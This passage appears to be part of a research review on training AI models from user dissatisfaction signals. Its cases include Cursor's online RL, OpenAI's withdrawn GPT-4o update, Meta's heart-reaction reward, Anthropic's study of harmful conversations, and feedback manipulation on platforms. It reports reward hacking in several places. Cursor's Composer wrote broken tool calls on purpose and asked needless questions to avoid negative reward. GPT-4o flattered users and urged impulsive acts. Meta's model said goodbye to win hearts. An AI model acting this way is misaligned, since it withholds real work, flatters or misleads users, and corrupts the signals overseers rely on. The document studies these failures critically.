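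The closest they come is the last row of the table, which is also their comparison with preference labels. For that row, they took rejected answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored several answers to each prompt, and had the model write new preferred ones. On WildBench, complaints worked slightly better for the smaller model and GPT-4's labels slightly better for the larger one. Users' complaints seem to identify answers to avoid about as well as GPT-4 does, and they are free. But the comparison doesn't use human preference labels, and it uses only half of each GPT-4 label because DRIFT discards the preferred answer.

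### Whether the two papers disagree

Liu and colleagues found that training on complaints hurt performance on WildBench, while Wang and colleagues found that it helped. The two methods use complaints differently, which explains most of the conflict. Liu and colleagues used what the complaint said, training models on answers that followed its instructions. DRIFT, the method from Wang and colleagues, mainly uses the fact that someone complained to select an answer the model should avoid.

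Wang and colleagues also ran a version of DRIFT in which the model wrote the preferred answer without seeing the complaint. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored 51.0 on WildBench instead of 51.7, and 45.5% on AlpacaEval instead of 46.6%. The content of the complaints contributed very little, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues found on WildBench.

The KTO results are harder to reconcile with DRIFT's. Liu and colleagues also used KTO to push models away from criticised answers, yet Vicuna became worse on WildBench after training on either WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. Mistral improved a great deal with WildChat but hardly at all with LMSYS-Chat-1M. The most likely reason is that the two methods used different good examples. KTO pulled the models towards answers that users had praised, but many of those answers came from older chatbots, and some of the praise came from people encouraging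 harmful behaviour. DRIFT pulled them towards newly generated answers from a stronger model. The two studies also used different base models and different ways of detecting complaints, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

### Judges that miss the correction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) offer another explanation for the poor results. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they argue that complaints do improve answers but that the language models used as judges often fail to detect the improvement.

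The researchers began with good answers to 500 hard prompts and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them. In one example, Gemini changed a database command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. It also wrote a complaint about each error. Then Gemini and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, each tried to improve the answers, with and without the complaint. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 real complaints from public chats.

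| | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it | Judge picked the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers cases in which only the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem. A stronger Gemini model judged which answer was better and could also declare a tie. On planted errors, it picked Gemini 3 Flash's fixed answer only a little over half the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think a model that can't find an error on its own also struggles to recognise the correction. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's answers, it was right 88% of the time on errors it could fix unaided and 72% of the time on errors it could fix only with the complaint.

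Qwen fixed more errors when the complaint was more detailed. On a smaller set of planted errors, it fixed 49% without help, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. Like the Berlin Wall example, this suggests that a bare negative mark is somewhat useful and that a correction is more useful, provided it is right.

The evidence from planted errors is good because those complaints are true by design. The results on real complaints are weaker. Another language model decided whether each answer had fixed the problem, and its agreement with a human annotator was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. It also judged success by whether the answer did what the complaint asked, which favors a writer who has seen the complaint. When the pairwise judge sees only the original prompt, it may sometimes be right to prefer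 the other answer.

The argument can explain some of the reward model's preferences in the study by Liu and colleagues, but it can't easily explain the contrast between their two benchmarks. GPT-4 judged both, so if it undervalued corrections, the benefit should have been hidden on MTBench too. Also, Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but didn't train any models, so they did not test whether the improvements would carry over to new prompts.

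### Training on the follow-up message

In a project at Meta, Jin and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrite its answers in response to what users said next. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the rewrites to the originals. As a control, they used rewrites made without those messages.

OpenAI's o3 model compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's earlier conversations into account. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on the control rewrites and 52.0% after training on the rewrites that used the feedback. On AlpacaEval, which doesn't take individual users into account, the two kinds of rewrite were nearly equal, at 34.7% and 35.2%. Follow-up messages were therefore more useful for learning individual users' preferences than for improving answers in general,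 as we would expect if about half of complaints are personal.

Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer, along with other poor examples. This filtering raised the average gain over the untrained model from 2.5 to 23.4 points on the user-based tests and from 3.3 to 17.7 on the standard ones. Most of the benefit depended on the filtering, so complaints did not replace the reward model here.

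The complaints also don't always match the answers in the training data. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's and kept the users' messages. Many of the complaints were therefore about ChatGPT's original answers, and some of the replacements may not have had the same fault.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way to train on follow-up messages without detecting complaints or rewriting answers. They show the model its own answer twice, once as it originally appeared and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. For each token (a word or part of a word), they calculate

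signal = log(probability after seeing the follow-up / probability before seeing it)

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more probable and those with a negative signal less probable. In the Berlin Wall example, the model might give "1988" a probability of 60% without the user's reply and 2% with "No, it was 1989" in its context. The signal would then be −3.4 for the year and near zero for "9 November", so the method can locate the error as precisely as a corrected pair does. If the user changes the subject instead, her message hardly alters the probabilities, and the model learns almost nothing.

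Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback raised its AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9 and its score on a set of hard maths and coding prompts from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised the first score to 50.7 but lowered the second to 13.4. The method can therefore work with unfiltered chats, but it works better with conversations selected because they contain feedback. A smaller Qwen model gained more on AlpacaEval but became slightly worse on the hard prompts.

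This method has the same difficulty with personal requests as the one Liu and colleagues tested, because it trains the model to respond as if it had already read the user's next message. In one example, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and training makes words such as "Hey" less likely in future emails, which is useful if the model serves only that user. In tests with simulated users, a personal copy of the model learned to write concisely and casually within about 50 exchanges, and it adapted when the user's preferences reversed.

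The method also relies on the model to assess whether the user is right. If a user insists that the Berlin Wall fell in 1990 and the model accepts the claim, the training signal will lower the probability of the correct year. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method alone can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

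## What happened when companies trained deployed models on user reactions

The studies of public chat logs trained models on old conversations and mostly used other language models to judge the results. A company with a popular product can instead train on reactions to its current model, release a new version within hours, and check whether users complain less. Cursor, OpenAI and Meta have published accounts of training deployed models on user reactions.

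### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trained its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.

Companies train coding models mainly in simulations, where the model works on a copy of a real programming task. Engineers can copy the computer closely, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to imitate. Cursor therefore added training on real sessions, in a repeating cycle:

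1. Programmers work with the current version of Composer, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. Training changes the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

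The whole cycle takes about five hours, so programmers could get several new versions in a day. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the programmer's code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied messages 3.13% less often. If these are relative changes, a complaint rate of 10% would fall to about 9.7%.

The new version also responded 10.3% faster. Shorter waits may have made users more forgiving, which could explain some of the fall in complaints. Speed is less likely to explain why programmers kept more of the code. But programmers also keep faulty code when they don't notice the fault, so an edit they keep isn't always good.

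Jackson and colleagues say that part of the reward comes from the model's edits, but they don't publish the formula or say whether dissatisfied messages count towards it. If both measures were part of the reward, the test mainly shows that training improved the measures it rewarded. Meta's test of its Reels survey had the same limitation.

### How Composer avoided bad marks

Composer also found ways to increase its reward without writing better code, which researchers call reward hacking.

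Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Sometimes it writes a call that the editor can't carry out. Cursor at first dropped these cases from the training data, and Composer learned to write broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

To see why, suppose a successful attempt earns +1 and a failed one −1. On a task where the model succeeds 30% of the time, a real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call earns 0, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data and counting them as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the average for any attempt with some chance of success.

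Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because Cursor's reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. This was harder to correct, since a question is sometimes the right response to an ambiguous request. But a flaw in the reward function kept favouring questions over edits, however rare edits became. Cursor's engineers, who were monitoring how often Composer edited code, saw the rate falling and changed the reward to stabilise it.

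In both cases, Composer avoided a negative signal by giving the user no code to reject. Any developer who penalises displeasure and treats inaction as neutral creates the same incentive. A fall in complaints is therefore a good sign only if the model is still doing as much work. The survival rate of edits has a similar weakness, because it would also rise if a model attempted only easy edits. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many edits each version made in the A/B tests.

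They argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a programmer who needs working code will notice that it's missing. This argument is fair for broken tool calls, but weaker for unnecessary questions, which a user may answer without complaining, and it fails when users like what the model is doing wrong.

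### When no suggestion is the better choice

Before Composer, Cursor used the same approach on Tab, its autocomplete model. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each time the programmer types or moves the cursor, the model tries to predict what she will do next. If it shows a suggestion, she can accept it with one key or keep typing, which counts as a rejection. Most rejections are passive signals, since she is only continuing her work.

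Showing nothing is often right here, because the code so far may not reveal what the programmer wants. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how a reward can set the point at which a suggestion becomes worthwhile. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

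This is above zero only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will stay silent below that point. More generally, if acceptance earns a, rejection costs b and silence earns c, the model should show a suggestion when

p > (b + c) / (a + b)

The first row of the table is Cursor's example. The other two show what happens when a developer changes one of the rewards.

| Accepted | Rejected | No suggestion | Chance of acceptance needed |
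|---|---|---|---|
| +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 50% |
| +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.10 | 15% |

If a developer triples the penalty for a rejected suggestion, the model will withhold even suggestions that programmers would accept nearly half the time. A small penalty for staying silent makes it show more suggestions. Composer's unnecessary questions were a similar problem, because the reward penalized them too little.

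Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the length of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another part of the code. GitHub's Copilot, a rival assistant, instead used a separate filter to decide which suggestions to show, according to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar. The filter calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance that the programmer would accept the suggestion.

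Tab learns through a policy gradient method, in which the model varies its behaviour at random and training favours whatever earned more. The method relies on the formula

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log p(action | situation))

The gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that rewarded actions become more probable and penalised ones less probable. The formula holds only if the actions come from the model being trained. After each update, reactions to the old version are out of date, so Cursor has to release the new version to get usable data. For Tab, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

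The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and programmers would accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. They would lose almost no suggestions they wanted and see 30% fewer they didn't want, so they would benefit much more from this model's silence than from Composer's.

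Some of the withheld suggestions may still have been useful. Programmers can't react to suggestions they never see, so if the model wrongly withholds suggestions in some situation, Cursor will find out only when random variation leads the model to show one. That happens less often as the model gets more consistent about withholding them.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

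OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. The account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, or the effect of thumbs-down from that of thumbs-up.

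Adding a reward based on user reactions can make training favour flattery even if nobody intends it. In a made-up example, a user asks about a weak business plan. The existing rewards give a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, so training favours the frank answer. A new reward based on predicted thumbs ratings gives the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the new reward makes up 30% of the total, the frank answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 and the flattering one gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76, so training now favours the flattering answer.

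OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Even if that is true on average, the ratings can still mislead a model because the exceptions aren't random. When users press thumbs-down on unwelcome truths, each of those ratings trains the model to be less frank.

OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none that guided the launch measured flattery. In a small A/B test, the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users appeared to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal a problem with the training reward, since both relied on whether users liked the answers.

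OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and it began a full rollback on Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not paid enough attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy one flattering answer but find the fiftieth grating, and a rating of a single answer can't show this. OpenAI also thanked the people who had spoken up. Users could evidently object to the model's general manner even though their ratings of individual answers had helped to produce it.

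OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, test for flattery before each launch, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

### Meta's training on "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Meta in much more detail and includes a randomised test of the result. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to choose a heart, which they do for about one answer in 1,000.

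The researchers first compared hearts with thumbs by checking which users were still active in the second week after their first visit. Users who gave hearts were the most likely to return, followed by those who gave a thumbs-up, and a thumbs-down was associated with a lower chance of returning. These patterns held after the researchers controlled for factors such as how many prompts a person sent on the first day. This is some evidence that a thumbs-down reflects more than passing irritation, although people who were already about to leave may have been quicker to press it.

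Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which would get a heart reaction. Answers without a heart, which made up most of the data, counted as negative examples. The model gave low scores to some justified refusals because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to offset the problem.

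Finally, Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from expert annotators, but they gave different weights to predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
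| Hearts per million answers, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 1% to 19%, and it is probably too narrow because the researchers treated every prompt as independent. Meta had assigned whole users to each version, not individual prompts, and one user can send many hearts.

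Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because only the differences between rewards matter. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the original model's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

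The trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

The aggressive version also began to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye every time. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. The reward model learned this correlation, even though saying goodbye doesn't make users happier.

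The researchers found no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but it still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users may be glad to lose questions such as "How can I help you further?", but dropping a useful question leaves them with a worse answer. Composer asked too many questions and Meta's model asked too few, both because of how the reward treated questions.

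Before this training, the reward model had looked very reliable. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Meta had not trained those versions to win hearts, so an answer that scored well was probably a pleasant one. Once Meta trained the chatbot directly on the score, saying "bye" was an easier way to raise it. Han and colleagues found that lowering the weight on hearts was an effective remedy, and they suggest a stricter one, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

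### Harmful conversations that users rate highly

Flattery and needless goodbyes mostly irritate users, and users complained to OpenAI about the flattery within days. They are less likely to complain about a misleading answer they welcome.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for three patterns that could weaken a user's judgment. In the first, the chatbot encourages a false belief, for example by agreeing that strangers are spying on the user. In the second, the user lets the chatbot decide moral questions, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In the third, the user hands over personal decisions, for example by having the chatbot write a message to that partner and sending it unchanged.

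Severe cases are rare. The most common kind, severe encouragement of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Milder cases are more frequent, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate level of one of the three patterns. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

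To find out how users felt about these patterns, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three patterns, conversations that showed it at a moderate or severe level had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The tendency held in every subject area, so it can't be explained merely by people rating personal chats more kindly than failed coding sessions.

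In conversations with signs that harm had already happened, ratings were again above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Most of these users still held the belief, so they had no reason to object. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values. For example, one user sent a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote "I should have listened to my own intuition". The contrast is partly due to the researchers often recognising the second kind of harm by the user's regret. It still shows that a complaint depends on the user noticing the harm and returning to the same chat to report it.

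These ratings don't prove that users prefer harmful answers. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. People who rate conversations also differ from those who don't, and the mix of raters may change. Sharma and colleagues found that the harmful patterns became more common in rated conversations during 2025, but this could happen without the chatbot behaving worse. They suggest that as models improve, users have fewer obvious failures to report, so emotional conversations make up more of what they rate.

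Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit one of the three patterns, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from increasingly large groups of answers. The share of harmful answers among those picked hardly changed as the groups grew. The preference model therefore did not tend to favour harmful answers, as users' ratings did, but training on it would not have removed them either. A chatbot trained directly on the ratings might learn to single out the most susceptible users.

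Asking for feedback later could help with harms that users don't notice right away. Jackson and colleagues expect Cursor's feedback to become less frequent but clearer as coding agents take on longer tasks, because programmers will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But someone who asked a chatbot whether to leave a partner may need months to judge the advice, and someone who still believes in the spies will give the chatbot a thumbs-up however long the company waits.

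### Claude Code's count of swear words

Companies also record messages from dissatisfied users without necessarily training on them. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, its coding assistant. A spokesperson quoted in *Inside Claude Code* blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak exposed no customer data.

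The next day, PCWorld's *Claude Code is scanning your messages for curse words* (2026) reported that the program checks users' messages for signs of frustration. The code searches each message for a fixed list of expressions, including "wtf", "this sucks" and "so frustrating". As quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026), PCWorld added that the leak did not show why Anthropic looks for these words or what it does with them.

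Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes Rahat Chowdhury, a developer who read the code, as saying that a match doesn't change how Claude Code behaves and only sends the label "is_negative: true" to the company's analytics. Alex Kim, another developer who read the code and published an analysis of the leak on the day it happened, told Scientific American in *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* that the label measures product health by showing whether users are getting more or less frustrated from one release to the next. Kim added that a word list costs almost nothing to run, whereas having a language model read every message would be expensive.

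Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment, but Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed the practice on social media. He said the company uses the signal to help judge whether people are having a good experience and displays it on a dashboard.

The code and Cherny's statement establish that Anthropic records the signal, but neither shows that the company trains models on it. The leaked code comes from the program that runs on the user's computer, so it wouldn't reveal how Anthropic trains its models.

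A word list is better suited to a dashboard than to training. It would flag "wtf, it works!" and a request to tidy up some "horrible" code, but miss a polite complaint. If such errors are equally common in every release, a rise in the rate of flagged messages still suggests growing frustration. But a model trained on the individual labels would learn from all the errors, and even a correct label doesn't identify what was wrong with the answer.

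User reactions that a company only tracks on a dashboard can still influence what it trains. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to help decide which versions of a chatbot to release, whether or not the hearts also serve as a reward. A talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) describes another indirect route, in which a company learns from user feedback and A/B tests what needs improvement, its engineers write tests and training problems to match, and the model is rewarded for solving those problems. According to ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026), Cursor now also uses an outer and an inner training loop. A model trained this way can't earn a reward simply by keeping users quiet, but the company may still choose the wrong problems if users complain about the wrong things.

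Angry messages can also reach a training set without the label. Anthropic's *Data usage* says the company trains on consumers' chats and coding sessions if they have left the training setting on, which would include any swearing. It doesn't train on business customers' sessions by default. But if a business customer reports a problem, for example with the thumbs-down button, the company may train on that chat, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* Answers to the short "How is Claude doing this session?" survey can't serve as training data. The data-usage page doesn't mention the list of swear words.

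Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned in Scientific American that a signal collected for one purpose can end up being used for others that users neither expect nor agree to. Anthropic has already loosened its rules for deliberate feedback. In an earlier version of *Data usage*, it promised to keep feedback transcripts from Claude Code for only 30 days and not to train generative models on them. The current version allows the company to keep transcripts sent with the feedback command for five years and to use the feedback to improve its products and services.

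## How users and models can manipulate dissatisfaction signals

When people know that a company acts on hides, reports or thumbs-down ratings, some use them to influence what the company does. A model trained to avoid complaints may also learn to manipulate the people who would make them.

### Reports meant to change what others see

In *When Users Control the Algorithms*, Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019) studied how Twitter users tried to influence the site's algorithms. They collected 8,875 tweets from late 2018 and early 2019 that contained the phrase "Twitter algorithm" or a close variant, and classified 718 by hand. About 17% described or attempted a way to control the algorithms.

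Some of these users wanted only to improve their own feeds, for example by muting accounts. Others acted together for a cause. In one thread, users urged each other to block and report accounts they believed belonged to paedophiles, hoping the group would disband. One person had been reporting child abuse as a threat of violence, unsure which category would work best. Another user complained that people were trying to get accounts they disliked suspended by reporting role-play that contained words like "kill".

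The people who filed these reports probably did dislike the posts. But a ranker that learns from reports is trained to treat each one as a sign that the user didn't want to see the post herself. A campaigner wants nobody to see it and may have gone looking for it. X ignores negative actions outside the home feed, which excludes some of these reports.

Shared blocklists can skew a ranker even when no one intends to deceive it. Some Twitter users joined groups in which one member's block automatically applied to all the others. A model that counted every block separately would count one person's judgment hundreds of times. Burrell and colleagues describe these groups as an effective response to mob harassment, and argue that collective control can be legitimate and that platforms shouldn't treat all of it as cheating.

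A sample limited to tweets that mention the algorithm can't show how common strategic reporting is. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, written by platform staff and researchers, says that people often use controls strategically to influence what others see.

### How a cap affects a campaign and a minority

According to the same review, platforms have tried to defend against manipulation by capping how much negative signals count, normalising those signals, or scoring how far they trust each user. The review gives no figures on how well these defences work.

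Suppose 10,000 people see each of three posts. A coordinated group of 200 people reports the first. The second insults a small minority, and 120 of its members report it. The third is a dull advert, which 20 people report.

| Post | Reports | Counted with a cap of 20 | Counted after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of a campaign | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Insult to a minority | 120 | 20 | 60 |
| Dull advert | 20 | 20 | 20 |

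The cap removes 90% of the campaign's effect, but it also removes 83% of the effect of the minority's complaint, and the ranker now treats the insult like the advert. Raising the cap to 100 would make both the complaint and the campaign count five times as much.

One way to normalise is to give less weight to people who report often, as in the last column. A report from someone who reports one post in 1,000 counts in full. The campaigners report one post in 50, so each of their reports counts as 0.05. The members of the minority report one in 500, so each of theirs counts as 0.5. Facebook applied the same principle when it gave less weight to people who habitually hid posts.

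Normalising separates the two groups well here only because the campaigners report more often. If members of the minority face so much abuse that they too report one post in 50, their 120 reports will count as only 6. The method also gives full weight to campaigners who rarely report anything else.

According to the review, platforms can use trust scores to decide whether a report should demote a post immediately or send it to a human reviewer, and to find people who coordinate to push content up or down. The review doesn't explain how to calculate a score. An obvious basis is how often reviewers have upheld a person's earlier reports, but if reviewers don't recognise an insult, the people who report it will get lower scores. Hides would also be hard to score this way, because a reviewer can check whether a post broke a rule but not whether the user wanted to see it.

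Facebook looks for negative reactions from many different kinds of people, which offers some protection against campaigns because they often come from one group. But a minority's complaint also often comes from one group, so this test would discount it too. On X, a hide mainly affects users similar to the person who hid the post, so campaigners would mostly change their own feeds.

### Users who know the system is watching

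Many people who adapt their behaviour to an algorithm simply want better recommendations, not to promote a cause. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows why such adaptation can help a platform at first and mislead it later.

In their example, a platform sorts viewers into three groups: those who watch only horror, only comedy, or anything. Suppose it has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and a viewer would enjoy 60 of the horror films and 10 of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform classifies her as someone who watches anything and makes half her recommendations comedies, so she likes 35% of what she sees. If she ignores the ten comedies, the platform treats her as a horror fan, and she likes 60%. The platform also benefits, because she clicks more often.

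But its data now suggest that she never wants a comedy. If the platform considers demoting toxic films, including many of the horror films she enjoys, it will expect her to click much less, though she might start clicking on comedies instead. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can predict that such a change will reduce clicks when it would actually increase them.

A platform that notices this behaviour may turn to signals that seem less deliberate, such as how fast people scroll, but users can learn to manipulate those too. The researchers suggest instead reducing the need for such tactics by offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback.

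Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, found in a large online survey that people choose content partly to influence later recommendations. They model this as a signalling game, in which the service first commits to a way of making recommendations and new users then choose content with that in mind. In the model, users can exaggerate how their tastes differ from everyone else's, which particularly affects minorities. For example, a jazz fan who also enjoys chart hits might skip the hits so that the service doesn't take her for a typical pop listener. One remedy the team proposes, according to a talk announcement from Caltech's Linde Institute, is to tell users that the service won't base recommendations on content that everyone likes. The jazz fan could then listen to the hits without worrying that they would affect her recommendations.

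*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that strategic behaviour by users would be fairly limited, if it existed at all. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told half the participants that their behaviour would shape personal recommendations at the end of the study, and the rest that it would help the researchers learn about people's musical preferences in general. Both groups heard songs drawn at random from the same pool.

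In a five-minute session, people who expected recommendations skipped an average of 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes. The songs were no worse for this group, so the extra skips came from what people believed about the algorithm. Participants seemed to be hurrying through the songs to give more feedback, even though this meant hearing less of the ones they enjoyed.

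These skips had in effect become active signals, which can make each one more or less informative. Suppose the attentive listener from the earlier example learns that her skips shape her recommendations. She starts skipping 95% of unwanted songs instead of 80%, and 50% of wanted ones instead of 20%. The chance that a skipped song is unwanted falls from 80% to 66%. But the chance that a song she lets play is unwanted also falls, from 20% to 9%, so a recommender could learn more from what she doesn't skip. A model trained on her old behaviour would overestimate both probabilities.

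Beliefs about the algorithm also affected deliberate feedback. Participants gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes when Cen and colleagues told them that the algorithm would give more weight to those buttons, but only 6.4 when told that it would give more weight to listening time. A company could therefore reduce dislikes just by announcing that it now uses watch time.

About 47% of participants said they used such tactics on real services, but ChatGPT classified their answers, and its estimates varied widely across ten attempts. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated, hoping to hear similar bands. The experiment shows that people adapt when a researcher has just reminded them of the algorithm, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use. Still, together with the Mozilla volunteers who avoided videos they wanted to see, it casts doubt on the prediction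 of very limited strategic behaviour.

### Votes that change a chatbot for everyone

False ratings can do wider damage on a chatbot because all its users share one model. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested early defences at Meta. They trained a small program to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users, half of them "helpers" who labelled messages correctly and half "trolls".

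In the main test, the trolls reversed 80% of their labels. In a harder test, they sent only toxic messages without obvious swear words and marked them all as safe. The table shows the program's error rate in each test. With helpers alone, the error rate was 4%.

| Defence | Reversed labels | Disguised toxic messages marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
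| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove the worst users, and suspicious messages from the rest | 12% | 28% |
| Remove every false label | 8% | 5% |

The last row shows the best possible result, which the researchers could calculate only because they had created the false labels themselves. The combined filter came fairly close to this result against reversed labels. Checking a user's whole record helped because trolls tended to mislabel repeatedly. None of the filters helped against the disguised messages, and most made the errors worse. The researchers suggest the program struggled partly because it had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from.

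The filters treated a label as suspicious when it disagreed with a model trained on other labels. They would therefore flag honest people with unusual views as well as trolls. In the main test, only 54% of the messages that the combined filter removed should have been removed.

Ju and colleagues also examined real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that Meta ran at the time. Paid workers rated 31% of the users' messages as poor quality, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. Looking at a user's other messages again helped to identify the bad ones. The error rates come from a program far smaller than current chatbots and trained on about 200 messages, but looking at a user's whole record could well help with larger programs too.

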